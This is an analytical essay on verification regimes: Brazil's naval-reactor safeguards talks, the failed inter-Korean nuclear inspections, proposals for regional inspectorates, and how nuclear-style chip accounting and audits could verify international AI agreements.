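The talks have lasted more than four years. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) records that Brazil submitted a proposal in May 2022 and that the IAEA presented its own ideas later that year. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information for the prototype reactor and, with the IAEA and ABACC, tested a procedure for checking the reactor's design without exposing secrets. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント* (2025) noted in November 2025 that the discussions had accelerated. In May 2026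 Brazil still described the procedures as under development, and in June the European Union told the Board that consultations were continuing. Once the parties agree, Grossi will send the arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action".

Brazil maintains that Article 13 does not require it to sign an Additional Protocol, but diplomats in Vienna have said that approval would be difficult without one, The Rio Times reported. Both can be right, because the Board's members may ask for more assurance than the agreement requires. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that the submarine is 13 years late, so there is plenty of time to agree on an arrangement for it. The prototype on land will need one sooner.

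Australia is negotiating a similar arrangement for submarines under its AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States. It plans to receive sealed reactors with highly enriched uranium, which is far closer to weapons material than Brazil's fuel will be. But Australia does not enrich uranium, and its Additional Protocol lets the IAEA look for a secret plant that could process the fuel. Brazil will have more of the technology needed to misuse its fuel, and the IAEA has fewer rights to look for undeclared work there. *Agenda item 5(e)*, from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, argues that any arrangement with Brazil should let the IAEA meet its technical objectives throughout the programme's life.

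Critics writing in InDepthNews object that naval exemptions create a two-tier safeguards system. More countries are seeking such exemptions. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that South Korea asked for consultations in September and reaffirmed its commitment to its Additional Protocol. Of the three countries seeking exemptions, only Brazil is negotiating without an Additional Protocol.

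## The inter-Korean inspections that never took place

In December 1991, North and South Korea agreed to inspect each other for nuclear weapons. Brazil and Argentina signed their safeguards agreement with the IAEA the same month, and ABACC, their joint inspection agency, has since carried out thousands of inspections. The inter-Korean inspections never took place, according to NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*. Negotiators from the two Koreas met 32 times in just over a year but couldn't agree on which sites inspectors could visit.

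### A ban on enrichment and reprocessing

The Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, which entered into force on 19 February 1992, has six short articles. In the text published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, both Koreas renounce nuclear weapons and promise to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Under Article 3 they also give up plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. This goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows its members both kinds of plant under safeguards.

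The ban was South Korea's idea. *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon, 1994) describes how President Roh Tae-woo renounced both technologies in November 1991 to pressure the North, which the South suspected of building a large reprocessing plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The North had wanted a nuclear-weapon-free zone that would also end American nuclear protection of the South, but on 26 December it dropped this demand and proposed a draft much like the South's. Cheon, who worked at a South Korean state research institute, suggests that the North changed its position because it needed better relations with the United States and Japan, which both wanted the nuclear question settled first.

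The declaration's ban on reprocessing probably made inspections harder to start. Argentina and Brazil's agreement permits enrichment, so an Argentine inspector at a Brazilian enrichment plant checks the uranium. A South Korean inspector at a North Korean reprocessing plant would have found a breach immediately, because the plant itself was banned. According to the history website Bunk, the North was finishing such a plant when it signed the declaration, and called it a "radiochemical laboratory". Hans Blix of the IAEA visited in May 1992 and reported that the building was 80 per cent complete and would be a reprocessing plant once finished. But without the ban, the North could have separated plutonium legally, which the South most wanted to prevent.

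### Two ways to say no

Article 4 provides for inspections of sites "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". A Joint Nuclear Control Commission was to determine the procedures.

Each government could therefore block inspections by rejecting a site or by withholding its consent to the procedures. If the South chose the North's air base at Sunchon, for example, the North could refuse the inspection without breaking the declaration. Without agreed procedures, no inspections could take place at all. The declaration named no third party to settle such disputes.

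Brazil and Argentina avoided this problem by placing all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities under inspection. Argentine inspectors can visit a Brazilian plant because it holds uranium, and Brazil does not have to approve each choice of plant. ABACC's governing commission also has equal numbers from each country, but a deadlock there would not close the plants to inspectors.

### Fifty-six places or every American base

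In mid-December 1991, before the declaration, South Korea first proposed a small trial in which each side would inspect one military and one civilian site of the other by 31 January. It offered Kunsan air base, which American forces used, and a civilian nuclear facility, and asked to inspect Sunchon and Yongbyon in return. It also wanted both sides to agree first to scrap their reprocessing plants. The North put off the discussion.

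The Joint Nuclear Control Commission began work on 19 March 1992. Cheon sets out the positions at its first round of meetings:

| Subject | South Korea's proposal | North Korea's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Nuclear sites for nuclear sites, military bases for military bases | Both sides dispel each other's suspicions at the same time |
| Sites in the North | Up to 56 visits a year, 20 of them to military bases | Yongbyon |
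| Sites in the South | The same numbers | All American military bases, at the same time |
| Regular inspections | Every quarter, at places both sides have agreed on | None on a fixed schedule |
| Challenge inspections | Up to 12 a year, at 24 hours' notice, with no right to refuse | Rejected as contrary to Article 4 |

South Korea proposed opening military bases only to challenge inspections, which it called "special inspections". The proposal allowed 20 visits to bases but only 12 special inspections a year, so some inspections would have had to cover more than one base to use all the visits. If the North had hidden a weapon at one of 400 military sites, visits to 20 sites chosen at random would have had a 5 per cent chance of including the right one. The proposal therefore depended on good intelligence about where to look. It also depended on giving the North too little notice to clear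 a site.

The North had a fair legal objection, because Article 4 requires agreement on the sites and the South wanted to choose them alone. The South could have replied that the North would agree to the sites in advance by accepting the procedures. But this interpretation still needed the North's consent.

The North's demand to see all American bases at once also had some technical merit. A bomb is easy to move, so if inspectors visit bases one after another, the host can shift it to a base they have already checked. Simultaneous visits prevent this. The same reasoning applies to North Korean bases, but the North did not offer any of them for inspection.

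The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a fair exchange. Roh had announced in December 1991 that American nuclear weapons had been removed from the South, and the North argued that it was entitled to verify this. The South replied that its nuclear plants had been open to the IAEA since 1975 and that Yongbyon soon would be too. It refused to trade access to bases that no outsider had ever inspected for access to a complex that the IAEA would see anyway. South Korea also could not open American bases without American consent.

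In June 2026 South Korea's unification ministry released 3,836 pages of records of these negotiations. *사반세기 전 ‘비핵화 공동선언’ 막전막후…남북 32차례 치열한 협상* (2026), a report in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a South Korean business newspaper, describes how relations soured. At the commission's thirteenth meeting, in December 1992, the southern chairman, Gong Ro-myung, handed over a newspaper with a photograph of the North's leader, Kim Il-sung, beside Stalin. His northern counterpart, Choe U-jin, tore it up. When Gong asked Choe why he was tearing a picture of his great leader, the northern delegation was horrified and called it a provocation. The records end in January 1993, when the two sides had still agreed on nothing.

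A ministry official blamed the failure on the North's uncompromising attitude and delaying tactics, and on the South's weakness as a negotiator. This is the South's assessment, based on its own papers, and North Korea has not published its records.

### Team Spirit and the IAEA's inspections

Team Spirit was a large annual military exercise by American and South Korean forces, which the North described as a rehearsal for nuclear war. On 7 January 1992 the South announced that it would cancel that year's exercise. At the same time, the North promised to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and it did so on 30 January. Kim Il-sung told southern delegates that the North had no nuclear weapons and no need to make any.

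The exercise was useful in bargaining, but it could also end the talks. When the allies planned to resume it, North Korean negotiators called them robbers who wanted to practise nuclear war on sacred Korean soil. The North also cited the presence of American troops as a reason to refuse mutual inspections.

The Team Spirit military exercises probably affected the timing of the talks' collapse more than the outcome. The South had cancelled the 1992 exercise in January, but the two sides were still deadlocked in March over which sites to inspect. Cancelling the exercise again would have removed one of the North's stated reasons for refusing inspections, but the commission would still have had no procedures for them.

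The IAEA's inspections in the North gave the United States and Japan some of what they wanted, which weakened the North's reason to also admit South Korean inspectors. Cheon feared that the rest of the world would lose interest in mutual inspection once IAEA visits became routine. They did not become routine, because the IAEA found discrepancies in the North's accounts and requested a special inspection. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT in protest, as The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's NPT Withdrawal Declaration Triggers US-South Korea 'Emergency'* recounts. The IAEA's request resembled the South's proposal for challenge inspections, since both would have taken inspectors to places the North had not offered to show.

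Cheon argues that mutual inspection could still have supplemented the IAEA's work. Korean inspectors would have shared a language and culture with the people they questioned, and they could have visited uranium mines, refineries and annex buildings that the IAEA's routine inspections did not cover. But these advantages depended on wider access than the IAEA had, which the North was refusing to grant.

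Cheon also considered on-site inspection a poor place to begin. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted it only after years of hotlines, notifications and exchanges of data. Cheon proposed that the South give up challenge inspections and that the North stop demanding access to every American base. Both would then start with nuclear material and plants, and inspect military bases only in exceptional cases. This would have brought the Korean scheme closer to ABACC's and left less room for political argument, though it would have missed any secret work elsewhere in the North.

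### The same conditions in South America and Korea

Brazil and Argentina had several advantages over the Koreas when they agreed to inspect each other:

| Condition | Brazil and Argentina | North and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier visits | Presidents toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988 | The South proposed trial inspections, but none took place |
| Civilian control | Civilian presidents in both countries from 1985 | An elected president in the South, a totalitarian government in the North |
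| Outside allies | No ally's bases to inspect | American bases in the South, with nuclear weapons until 1991 |
| Symmetry of facilities | Both had enrichment plants | A reprocessing plant only in the North, American bases only in the South |
| Secret programme | Both had told each other about secret enrichment; Brazil admitted to a military test site in 1990 | The North was building a plant that it had promised not to have |

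All five differences favoured Brazil and Argentina, so comparing the outcomes cannot show which differences mattered. The history of the Korean talks is more helpful.

The North's unfinished reprocessing plant seems the best explanation for why the inspections never took place. Inspectors would have exposed a breach of the declaration, and the North could keep them out indefinitely by refusing to agree on procedures. The South Korean article *A Study on the Nuclear Development of North Korea* (1992) warned at the time that the declaration could succeed only if the North sincerely intended to give up nuclear weapons. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2017) show that President George H. W. Bush's administration knew the North might be negotiating in bad faith, but still considered talks the best option.

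A secret programme does not necessarily rule out mutual inspection. Brazil stopped denying that its military test site existed before it signed the agreement with Argentina, so inspections could no longer expose it. North Korea, however, was still hiding the purpose of its plant while it negotiated.

The two sides argued largely about the American bases, but the bases may not explain why they failed to agree. If the North had mainly wanted to confirm that the American weapons were gone, Kunsan would have been a useful place to start. It put off the offer to inspect Kunsan, which suggests that it was using the bases at least partly to avoid inspections at home. It may also have feared that inspecting one base would prove nothing, while access to Yongbyon would reveal a great deal. This imbalance is hard to separate from the role of outside allies, because the bases were the main thing the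 South had that the North lacked.

It is equally hard to tell whether the North refused inspections to hide its secret programme or out of general secrecy. Cheon notes that the North also refused to exchange observers at ordinary military exercises, where observers would not have seen a reprocessing plant. A similarly closed state without a weapons programme might therefore have refused inspectors too.

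Civilian control helped Brazil and Argentina overcome military officers' objections. It probably explains less about Korea, where Kim Il-sung could have ordered his officials to admit inspectors. The presidential tours in South America were partly a sign that both governments were already willing to open their plants. Visits to Yongbyon and Kunsan might have built some trust, but a North Korean government willing to allow them would have been more open to inspections even without them.

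Before mutual inspection can start, both governments must be willing to reveal what is at their sites. It also helps if their agreement determines which sites are open, as the one between Brazil and Argentina does. Such a rule would probably not have opened Yongbyon, since the North might have refused to sign it. If the North had signed, however, keeping inspectors out would have been a clear breach rather than a permitted veto.

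### What became of the declaration

NTI reports that North Korea admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme in October 2002. The United States, Japan and South Korea declared this a violation of the Joint Declaration. North Korea announced in 2003 that the declaration was void, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026). In April 2018 the leaders of both Koreas again committed to a peninsula without nuclear weapons when they signed the Panmunjom Declaration, which Firstpost published in full.

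By June 2026 the North was calling denuclearisation an "irreversibly finalized" matter (The Korea Times, *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter*, 2026). The next month South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said his government had in effect abandoned its predecessor's policy of putting denuclearisation first (Park, *Seoul shifts from denuclearization-first to peace-first on NK, minister says*, 2026). Denuclearisation remains the long-term goal, but the South will now concentrate on stopping further development of the North's weapons (South China Morning Post, *Seoul drops ‘denuclearisation-first’ stance on Pyongyang*, 2026). In October South Korea, the United States and other partners reaffirmed their commitment to denuclearisation (The Korea Herald, *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*, 2026).

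South Korea's plans for naval nuclear propulsion may also conflict with the declaration. Article 2 allows nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and powering a warship is hard to describe as peaceful.

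## Proposals for regional bodies elsewhere

Euratom and ABACC are still the only regional bodies that send their own inspectors into nuclear plants. Since the 1990s, officials and researchers have proposed similar bodies for East Asia, the former Soviet Union, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, but nobody has set one up. Some organisations in these regions sound like Euratom but do different work.

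### Four meanings of "regional"

| Arrangement | Example | What it does | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Euratom, ABACC | Keeps accounts and visits plants in all member states | Its own inspectors and the IAEA |
| Network of authorities | ASEANTOM in Southeast Asia | Lets regulators meet, train and compare methods | National authorities and the IAEA |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone | Treaty of Pelindaba in Africa | Commits its members to have no nuclear weapons | The IAEA |
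| Jointly owned fuel plant | Urenco in Europe | Shares ownership of enrichment among several countries | Whoever already inspects the host country |

A paper by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, distinguishes nuclear-weapon-free zones from regional inspectorates, which are easily confused because both rest on regional treaties. The zone treaties for Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Africa provide for verification through IAEA safeguards instead of creating their own safeguards systems. Brazil and Argentina belong to the Latin American zone, yet they needed a separate agreement to create ABACC, their joint inspectorate.

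### An Asian Euratom

In the mid-1990s, forecasters expected Asia's nuclear capacity to double by 2010, with most of the growth in Japan, South Korea and China. Japan and other East Asian countries proposed an "Asiatom" for joint work on nuclear programmes. *Asiatom* (Speier and Chow, 1996) examined how such a body would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. Others wrote of a "Pacificatom", and in 1997 the American analyst Robert Manning used the name "PACATOM". None of these bodies was created.

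Joining Asiatom would have done little to improve Japan's inspection terms, because its 1977 agreement with the IAEA already promised it treatment as favourable as Euratom's in return for a good national inspectorate. Japan would also have had to share control of its plants.

China's nuclear weapons would have been a further difficulty. Euratom's founders faced a similar problem with France, which wanted safeguards in other countries but not at home. According to Ozga, the French government told its parliament that Euratom would never control more than 20 per cent of the country's nuclear programme. The Dutch objected to a separate French military programme, but the others gave way because they wanted France to take part. Japan and South Korea would have had to accept a similar privilege for China, with which neither was allied.

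APLN's *An Asia–Pacific Nuclear Energy Community* (2020) took up the idea again and pointed out that Euratom's members gave it executive authority. This is probably the hardest feature to copy. Britain withdrew from the early Euratom negotiations. Ozga reports that it did so partly because it did not want to share nuclear secrets and patents or depend on uranium supplies it did not control. It joined Euratom only in 1973, as part of its entry into the European Communities.

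In *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Safeguards in the CIS and East-Central Europe* (1994), the former IAEA official David Fischer proposed a "Eurasiatom" of former Soviet republics and their neighbours, partly modelled on Euratom. The technical case was good because every reactor in the region was of Soviet design and manufacture, so inspectors who learned one plant would have understood many others. But the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania later joined the European Union, apparently preferring its larger market to a grouping based on similar reactors, and came under Euratom instead.

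### Networks in Asia and a commission in Africa

ASEANTOM, the network of nuclear regulators in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), has a broad mandate that includes safeguards. It does not inspect plants or work towards stricter regional rules, according to *Atoms for ASEAN*, a study from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip. The study adds that national rules in the region often fall short of IAEA recommendations. It proposes a legally binding regional safeguards system and jointly run fuel facilities, with Europe as the model.

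A regional inspectorate would have little to inspect, since no ASEAN country operates a nuclear power plant. Even Slovenia, which has one, receives only six to ten international inspections a year. Southeast Asia seems to need adequate laws and trained officials more urgently, and a network can help with both. The Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network, which national authorities founded in 2009, does this kind of work across a wider area. It is an informal forum, so it cannot make a government answer the IAEA's letters or give a regulator new powers.

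Africa's arrangement has a stronger legal basis in the Treaty of Pelindaba, which took effect in 2009 and created the African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE). Member states report to the commission on their nuclear activities. If one member accuses another of a breach and the commission finds the complaint substantial enough, it can ask the IAEA to carry out an inspection and can send its own representatives with the inspectors.

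Mutual inspections modelled on ABACC's would be one-sided in Africa. South Africa has the continent's only operating nuclear power plant, so its neighbours' inspectors would visit its facilities, but South African inspectors would have little to examine in return. That may change as Egypt completes its first reactors.

### Mutual inspection in the Middle East

Israel has long wanted a weapon-free zone in the Middle East to follow peace between the states and to rely on them to verify each other. Arab governments want Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept IAEA safeguards. The two sides have never agreed on whether peace or Israel's accession to the treaty should come first, so the region has no zone and no inspectorate to verify one.

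In December 2004 a workshop in Dubai considered a smaller zone for the Gulf, and Marzo (2004) presented ABACC's experience there in *Regional Arrangements*. ABACC was created after a series of joint presidential declarations on nuclear policy between 1985 and 1990. The Gulf states had no comparable record. Iran's secret enrichment programme had come to light only two years earlier, and Saudi Arabia had almost no nuclear industry for Iranian inspectors to visit.

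The agreement between Brazil and Argentina also allows either country to suspend or end it if the other seriously violates it. This threat is simple with two members, but in a Gulf inspectorate the other states would have to decide whether to expel the offender, carry on without it or abandon the arrangement, and some of them might be its allies.

### A shared enrichment plant

The more recent proposals for the Gulf concern a jointly owned enrichment plant. Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, and the physicist Frank von Hippel suggested one in October 2023. The Week's *Iran proposes regional nuclear consortium with Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2025) reports that Iranian officials thought the idea would reduce the risk of nuclear weapons spreading in the region, provide oversight beyond that of international inspectors, and tie the programme's fate to the political and economic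 interests of Iran's Arab neighbours.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, proposed a regional enrichment consortium during talks with the United States in Oman on 11 May 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Its members would be Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement. Two days later, a spokesman for Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, denied that anyone had raised the idea, Israel Hayom (2025) reported.

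By the end of the month, however, Washington had adopted an Omani version. In Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025), two people familiar with the offer describe a consortium that would enrich uranium for civilian use under IAEA and American monitoring. The United States wanted the plant outside Iran. According to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, Omani and Saudi officials discussed putting it on an island in the Persian Gulf so that Iran could say it was still enriching uranium and the United States could say the enrichment was not on Iranian soil.

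The plant's location would largely determine what the consortium achieved. If it were in Iran, Saudi and Emirati staff could notice misuse between inspections, but the Iranian government could expel them and keep the centrifuges. If it were elsewhere, Iran could not seize it so easily but would lose enrichment at home, which it had refused to give up. In either case, the partners would see only the shared plant and could not rule out a secret one. They might also learn how to build centrifuges themselves.

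War interrupted the negotiations in June 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that when they resumed, President Trump pressed Iran to stop enriching altogether. Iran said it had not enriched uranium since June, but it was blocking IAEA inspectors. On 2 March, the head of the IAEA (2026) told the Board of Governors that after new military strikes on Iran, the agency was concentrating on possible radiological emergencies. A consortium plant on another country's island would be compatible with an American demand for no enrichment in Iran, but the consortium remains a proposal.

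### The bilateral route in Saudi Arabia

The United States and Saudi Arabia have chosen an arrangement with no regional body. In July 2026 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which American law requires for major nuclear exports, and an accompanying bilateral safeguards agreement. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA but refuses an Additional Protocol. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that Argentina and Brazil are the only current American nuclear partners without an Additional Protocol.

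Despite its name, the bilateral agreement leaves the inspections to the IAEA. The Arms Control Association (2026), which reviewed the text, explains that the extra measures apply only at "covered sites". All enrichment, reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication under the cooperation agreement must take place at such sites. Saudi Arabia must list them, describe the buildings and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities. Together with the comprehensive agreement, this would give the IAEA the following rights:

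| Place in Saudi Arabia | What the IAEA may do |
|---|---|
| Plant with declared nuclear material | Carry out routine inspections |
| Any place on a covered site | Visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there, and take environmental samples |
| Uranium mine or mill that Saudi Arabia runs alone | Apparently nothing beyond the existing agreement |
| Suspected undeclared site | Request a special inspection, but no short-notice visit |

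If a visit to a covered site does not resolve the IAEA's question, the two governments must consult the agency immediately, but they do not have to open another site. The Arms Control Association and FDD (2026), an American research institute that usually favours a harder line on Iran, agree that this leaves a gap in inspections where a secret programme would be.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had said in September that something close to the protocol on some points was in the works, according to Reuters' *KSA mulls granting more powers to IAEA* (2026). At a press conference during the Board's meeting on 18 November, he called the result "very satisfactory" for "the specific agreement we have". He added that the protocol "provides more access" and that Saudi Arabia might adopt it in future. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*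 reports these remarks and notes that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs at least American acquiescence to win.

Grossi's judgement is reasonable if it concerns only plants built with American help, because the text gives inspectors access to whole sites at short notice, which a comprehensive agreement does not. The judgement does not extend to whether the IAEA could detect undeclared work elsewhere in Saudi Arabia, and his comment about access suggests that he knows this.

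The IAEA's Board has to authorise the task after a formal request from the two countries, as Ajel, a Saudi news site, reported in July. By the November meeting the text had gone to the Board for approval, and American lawmakers had not yet approved the cooperation agreement. Menton also objects that the text does not make clear whether plants that Saudi Arabia builds with other suppliers would be covered, and that it says only that the two governments "may contribute", although the IAEA is to be reimbursed.

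### What a new inspectorate would add

Supporters of regional inspectorates can cite the experience of ABACC's staff. Marzo reported in 2004 that its inspectors averaged about 15 years of relevant experience, and that the secretariat preferred to send them to the type of plant they worked with at home. A group of small countries could pool its few specialists in the same way. Regional inspection also gives neighbours first-hand knowledge of each other's plants, whereas the IAEA keeps most of what its inspectors learn confidential.

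ABACC's experience also shows that such expertise depends on the members' own systems. The two governments supplied inspectors, laboratories and consultants, and Marzo considers well-developed national authorities a requirement. A regional body meant to compensate for weak national authorities would therefore have trouble finding qualified staff.

Cost is a stronger objection in regions with few nuclear plants. ABACC had an annual budget of $3 million in 2004 and had carried out 400 person-days of inspections the year before, which comes to $7,500 per person-day. This excludes inspectors' salaries and equipment, which Argentina and Brazil paid for separately. If a region with few plants needed the same secretariat for only 40 person-days of inspection, each would cost $75,000. Most of this would be additional spending, because the IAEA would still have to make its own visits.

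A regional body could also become a substitute for stronger IAEA rights. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, a regional accounting arrangement can take the place of an Additional Protocol, at least provisionally, when a state buys enrichment technology. A group of Gulf states could therefore have a commercial reason to found an inspectorate that checked only declared material. Exporters could remove this incentive by accepting new regional bodies only if their member states also adopted the protocol.

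### Why there are only two

Euratom and ABACC both brought rivals together, so rivalry does not explain why other regions have no inspectorate. But in both cases the governments had already decided to improve relations and were pursuing wider economic integration, through the Common Market in Europe and later Mercosur in South America. East Asia and the Gulf have had no comparable project that includes the main rivals.

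Outside rewards also mattered. The United States offered reactors and fuel to Euratom partly because it wanted a united Western Europe, and Brazil and Argentina hoped to face less pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Timing may be the most important difference. Euratom and the common system of Brazil and Argentina both existed before their members accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards, so the members could bargain over the IAEA's role. Most countries in East Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa had already accepted such safeguards, or had promised to, when the idea of a regional body came up, so they no longer had that leverage over the terms.

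This explanation fits the Middle East less well, because Israel has never accepted comprehensive safeguards and could still bargain over them. The region would also benefit most from mutual confidence. But as in Korea, neighbours can inspect only what a government is willing to show, and in early 2026 Iran was not admitting even IAEA inspectors.

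## Layering national and international verification of AI

Euratom had inspected nuclear plants for years before the IAEA began to check its work. AI oversight seems to be developing in the same order. Governments and auditors are starting to check the companies that build the most capable AI models, but Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that no international regulator for AI exists.

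AI models depend on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train the models and then run them for users. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Inspectors could account for chips much as they account for fuel assemblies, but weights are harder to account for because anyone who has the file can copy it.

### Four arrangements in late 2026

The White House accord is a set of commitments that AI companies have made to the Trump administration. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding and reports that on 3 December the two sides agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the companies that met officials. Stan (2026), in *White House says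 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that these companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

An auditor hired by the company is not fully independent of it, and what an audit can verify depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits to data centres and continuous monitoring for deception, but the scale's creators consider this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

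Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). This is the nearest AI counterpart to Euratom, because the Commission can act against a company without going through its government. It can also impose fines, which are not among the sanctions in the Euratom Treaty. But many leading AI companies train their models outside the EU, whereas Euratom's inspectors work on the territory of member states.

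The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the Cold War, such channels also came before on-site inspection.

These four arrangements deal with companies, models and incidents. None is a state system of accounts, in which an authority knows how many chips a country has and where they are.

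### Certifying states or inspecting companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. It would judge whether a state had adopted agreed safety standards and could enforce them, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation. National regulators would license AI companies and large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 chips. Participating states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

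Trager and colleagues want to keep the international body away from the leading companies because its staff could learn how the companies train their models, and some governments might join the body to get that information. The body would monitor companies directly only where a state asked it to, for instance because the state could not afford a capable regulator.

To support this optional service, Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections. He said a sign would be less credible if it said the owner of the house had done the inspection. His remark also counts against their main proposal, under which the American and Chinese governments would each check their own companies. The international body would in effect delegate its conclusion about each company to the state. That may be good enough against careless companies,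 but it is much weaker if a government wants its companies to break the rules.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this approach indirect verification and do not say whether it is better or worse than direct inspection. They expect states to prefer direct inspection when checking others, because it gives more reliable information, and indirect verification when being checked, because it protects their secrets. The New Partnership Approach in nuclear safeguards suggests a compromise, since it allowed one inspector to do a job for both Euratom and the IAEA while each organisation still drew its own conclusion.

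*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "layers" to mean kinds of evidence rather than levels of government. Three of its six layers are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

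Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Owners of large data centres first declare their chips and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- It complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared groups of chips.

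Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as strong as that check. The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also start with chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats tracking chips as crucial, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that it helps to know how people use them and what the resulting models can do.

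### A material balance for chips

The formula for material unaccounted for (MUF) works for chips too. Suppose a national authority closes the annual balance of one large data centre:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory (PB) | 100,000 |
| Receipts (X) | + 30,000 |
| Shipments and recorded scrap (Y) | − 10,000 |
| Book inventory | 120,000 |
| Closing physical inventory (PE) | − 119,000 |
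| Unaccounted for | 1,000 |

Chips are discrete items, like sealed fuel assemblies, so the shortage should be zero. A shortage of this size could be due to chance if the chips were instead a powder that the operator could measure with a standard error of 0.5 per cent, or 600 chips. If every chip had its own identity number, as Trager and colleagues suggest, the authority could also list the missing ones.

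Missing chips may have an innocent explanation. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often develop faults and that operators want to replace them quickly. If technicians threw away 1,000 broken chips without recording it, the ledger would show the same gap as a theft. Requiring operators to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them would prevent most of this confusion.

The operator could also hide a removal by putting dummies in the racks. If 1,000 of the 120,000 chips were dummies, inspectors would need to test about 360 chips, chosen at random, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. Some chips could make the test easy because they can sign a message with a secret key they hold, which a dummy could not do.

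It is harder to say how many missing chips matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four ban training above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, from 10²⁴ in MIRI's proposal to 10²⁷ in two others. The table below shows how long missing chips would take to reach these limits if each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip researchers often use as a unit.

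| Missing chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium no matter how long its makers wait, but a small group of chips can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer. A "significant quantity" of chips therefore depends on the rule being verified and on how often inspectors count the chips. Under the strictest limit, the 1,000 missing chips in the example could complete a forbidden training run in a month, long before the next annual inventory.

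A world ledger would also start with a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. One owner with all of these in working order could reach even the 10²⁷ limit in about a month, but they are much more likely to be spread among many owners.

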